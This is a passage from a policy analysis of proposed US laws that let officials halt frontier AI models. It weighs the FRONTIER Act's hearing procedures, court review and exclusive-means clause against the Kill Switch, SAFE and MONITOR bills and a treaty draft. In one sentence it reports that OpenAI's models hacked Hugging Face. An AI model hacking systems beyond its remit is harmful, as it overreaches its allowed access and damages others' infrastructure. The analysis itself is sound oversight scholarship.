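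The civil penalty for disobeying is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. For a company that loses $30 million a day by obeying, paying the fine could be cheaper than complying. But the attorney general could also get an injunction without proving irreparable harm, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably deter executives more than the fine.

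### What does the Secretary have to prove?

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal rules on suspending government contractors define it as information that supports a reasonable belief. That standard is lower than "more likely than not", which makes it suitable for a short halt.

The trigger is also lower than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a distant disaster. If Kestrel is running today and might help someone attack a power grid in two years, the Secretary could argue that the risk exists now. A judge might well read "imminent" more strictly, because otherwise the word adds very little.

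Under another part of the bill, independent auditors would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough by comparing a model's benefits with its dangers, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Section 8 requires no such comparison, so the Secretary could halt a model that hospitals depend on without estimating what they would lose. The Secretary could issue a narrower order that applies only to certain users, uses or channels, or only while a given safeguard is missing, but nothing requires officials to consider this first.

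Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using the government's published testing methods, but only if the government has published any. This gives an official who wants more discretion a reason not to publish them. Developers would then lose both the assessment and the chance to learn in advance which results would lead to a halt.

The biggest gap in Norvane's rights is the lack of an impartial decider. The Secretary issues the order, picks the hearing officer and makes the final decision. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would advise but could not block anything. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions, although the Under Secretary would have to write rules for safety frameworks, audits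 and much else. If that office has few engineers, the hearings will suffer too, because the same people would probably have to check Norvane's answers.

The July bill could also miss some dangers. Its definition would exclude an attack that was certain to cause $900 million of property damage but injure nobody. The audits have gaps as well. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years need such an auditor, so a well-funded newcomer could train a dangerous model without one.

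Section 8 does not require the Secretary to act on a referral or to explain a decision not to. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days and a report twice a year, but the reports would cover only orders the Secretary issued, not those that staff drafted and the Secretary left unsigned. The same rule would not have required the nuclear regulators at Davis-Besse to explain not issuing an order.

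### When can a court step in?

Norvane generally can't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, a court may never rule on it. A 45-day halt at $30 million a day costs $1.35 billion, and section 8 offers no compensation. The Secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but an official who wanted to punish a company for its politics might be satisfied with one order.

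The bill makes a narrow exception for some constitutional claims. A developer can go to court at any time to argue that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's position or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. Anthropic's successful claim before Judge Lin instead concerned how officials had used a power and why, and it isn't clear that a retaliation claim would fit the exception. American courts usually demand very clear wording before they read a law as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but Norvane would spend part of its 45 days arguing over whether the court had jurisdiction.

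After a final order, Norvane can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in effect during the suit unless the judge suspends it, which requires determining that it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This test is harder to meet than the usual one, which lets judges grant a stay when a claim looks likely to succeed and waiting would do serious harm. Feldman's ruling against the drilling ban showed that a challenger can still meet it. If the Secretary halted every Norvane model over a fault in one, a judge would probably ask whether the reasons support so broad an order.

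The bill requires the courts to expedite cases but sets no deadline for a judgment. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case and still took six and a half months. If Norvane sued over a final order issued on day 45 and the case took that long, the Secretary would have to renew the order twice before the ruling. A developer's best chance of getting a mistake corrected quickly is therefore to persuade the official who made it.

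### The "exclusive means" clause

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued on that ground any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This may be the most valuable provision in the bill for companies, because officials could otherwise avoid the deadline by using a law that has none.

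The clause might not have stopped the June 2026 order, though. The Commerce Department relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of Anthropic's models, and it could argue that this is a different ground from catastrophic risk. The clause covers actions that rest "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a judge would have to determine the officials' real reasons. A judge can do this quickly. In the case over the Defense Department's designation, Judge Lin examined the officials' motives in a preliminary ruling less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, although her final judgment took until August.

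The clause could also cover informal pressure, since it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, and a phone call might count. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, it had no order to contest. Under section 8, it could have asked a court whether the request was an unlawful restriction, though a company that wants good relations with the government would probably not have tried.

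### What changed in November

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Two weeks later, Hashim and colleagues reported that Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan was still talking to him. The bill began with sponsors from both parties, so it may have lost its main Republican sponsor.

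The clearest change is that the revised bill doesn't override stronger state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors were targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The revised bill keeps the power to block dangerous models, but it may have changed or dropped the July deadlines.

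The change matters for due process because the exclusive means clause in the July text binds only federal officials. A state with its own power to halt models could act against Kestrel under a different procedure, and its order would stand even if Norvane won its federal hearing. A second regulator could also catch a danger that the first one misses.

California may be the first state to try to balance speed against the right to be heard. Its November 2026 report on AI recommends that a shutdown order bind while a court reviews it, but that a company be able to contest an ordinary corrective order before it takes effect. Officials could then use their strongest power quickly, and companies would get a fuller hearing when less is at stake. But the difference may also tempt officials to choose the harsher measure. An official worried about an AI model's answers on industrial control systems,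 for example, might shut the model down because an order to block those answers would have to wait for a hearing. The July FRONTIER Act avoids this because partial restrictions and full suspensions take effect equally fast.

### Four other proposals

A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would let the government block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the draft in October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

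The draft would give developers the impartial decision-maker that section 8 lacks and make it harder for officials to disguise a political order. The cost to the public depends on how quickly the judge rules. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance that Kestrel is dangerous, leaving it on costs $21.5 million a day more than switching it off. A ruling within 24 hours, as in the law on failing financial companies, would cost about that much. If the judge took 15 days, as Feldman did, the cost would be about $320 million. The draft would work much better if the judge could order a halt for a few days on weak evidence and then reconsider.

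Members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. The Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Department of Homeland Security would hold this power over systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

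Capability is a much broader trigger than imminent risk, because a model can be capable of attacking a power grid and still be quite safe behind good filters. Roll Call's account mentions emergencies such as a loss of control, which suggests that the sponsors have narrower cases in mind. If so, it would be better for the trigger to require an emergency, as Congress did for surface mines.

The two bills would also conflict. The July FRONTIER Act bars officials from using any other law to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, Homeland Security could have a kill switch that it wasn't allowed to use against such risks, and the first company to receive an order would object on that ground.

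The SAFE AI Act would involve the government earlier. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before anyone, including the company's own staff, used it. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

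On-site evaluators could settle many disputes without a hearing. A Norvane engineer could tell them about the factory password while they were setting up the test. They would also see failed tests that the company might prefer not to report. But they could become too friendly with the people they work beside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors based at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and it still accepted the owner's precautions too easily.

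Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills they compare, and see its timing as its biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. That delay is also a problem for companies. If the safety standards and testing are among the late measures, the Secretary could halt models for a year and a half before having the best evidence for doing so, and those early orders would look a lot like the one in June.

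The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. This would remove the usual incentive to drag out a case, because the model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it, even while the company appealed a refusal.

But a licensing system in effect halts every new model during the review. With the figures used for Kestrel, that is justified only if more than about 3% of new models are dangerous. Below that, releasing them and halting the ones that failed a test would do less harm. The case for licensing is stronger than it looks from this calculation, because a model that nobody uses yet has no customers to lose, although the developer still loses sales each day. If a fault turns up after approval, the regulator still has to decide whether to suspend the licence before or after hearing Norvane.

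Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute with published criteria would partly answer the Center for American Progress' complaint about secrecy, but it would not help much if the president could pressure the official who applies the criteria.

The other proposals differ from the July FRONTIER Act mainly in who decides and when the order becomes binding. Hashim and colleagues give no hearing deadlines or expiry dates for SAFE or MONITOR.

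| | FRONTIER provisional order | FRONTIER final order | Contrast with other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A judge in Anthropic's draft; Homeland Security in the kill switch bill |
| Trigger | Preliminary view that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding of such a risk | Capability for catastrophic harm in the kill switch bill |
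| Prior notice | Yes, unless the danger is too close | The provisional order comes first | California would let companies contest ordinary corrective orders beforehand |
| When the order binds | On receipt | On receipt | After a judge's finding in Anthropic's draft; under MONITOR, the model stays unreleased until approval |
| Hearing deadline | Request within 10 days, decision within 30 more | No second hearing | — |
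| Burden of proof | On the Secretary, who needs "adequate evidence" | In court, the company must show that the order is arbitrary or unlawful | On the government in Anthropic's draft |
| Court review | Only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Federal court in Washington, with no automatic stay | Before the order in Anthropic's draft; during a shutdown in California's report |
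| Expiry | 45 days at most | 90 days, renewable | — |

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the July bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The most useful procedural change would be a first review within about five days by someone outside the Commerce Department. The reviewer would need to check only a few facts, such as the model's version and whether a second team had reproduced the test. The halt could continue during the review, so the public would lose almost no protection.

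### Treaty drafts

International drafts must deal with states that may be rivals, and they are much less specific about hearings. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to build superintelligence, published a draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban AI training above a limit on computing power, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

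A state that suspects another of breaking the ban would first ask it for an explanation. If unsatisfied with the answer, it could request an inspection and take the matter to an executive council of member governments. The accused state would therefore get notice and a chance to reply. But those governments would have their own interests, and some might be competing with the accused state in AI. Norvane would have to rely on its own government to argue its case, even if the suspicion was about one of its data centres.

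MIRI's draft treaty also allows members to take protective action against a state when they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The target could dispute the action afterwards. The accuser may also be the judge, and a mistake could do far more harm than taking a chatbot offline. The rule lets members act without delay if a government is weeks away from building something that could end humanity. But a hostile state could use the same reasoning as an excuse, so the quality of the evidence matters more here than in any of the American bills.

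A treaty would also need to say whether a training run can continue while the council deliberates. If it can, the state may finish the forbidden model before the council decides. If the run has to stop whenever another state complains, rivals can disrupt each other's research by making accusations. A pause of about two weeks would limit both problems. The developer could save its progress and resume later, so it would lose time and electricity in a wrongful pause, but not the model. Inspectors could check the computing records during the pause, which would end automatically unless the council voted to extend it. If the state refused to let the inspectors in, the pause would not end automatically.

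A council's order would still have to work under national law. If Congress passed the July FRONTIER Act, the president could carry out an international order to halt an American model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8, unless Congress passed another law that expressly referred to it. The Commerce Secretary would have to make a separate determination and give Norvane its own hearing. If the Secretary found the council's evidence inadequate, or couldn't show it to Norvane because it came from another country's spies, the US order would lapse within 45 days. Kestrel would then come back online while the treaty still required it to be off.
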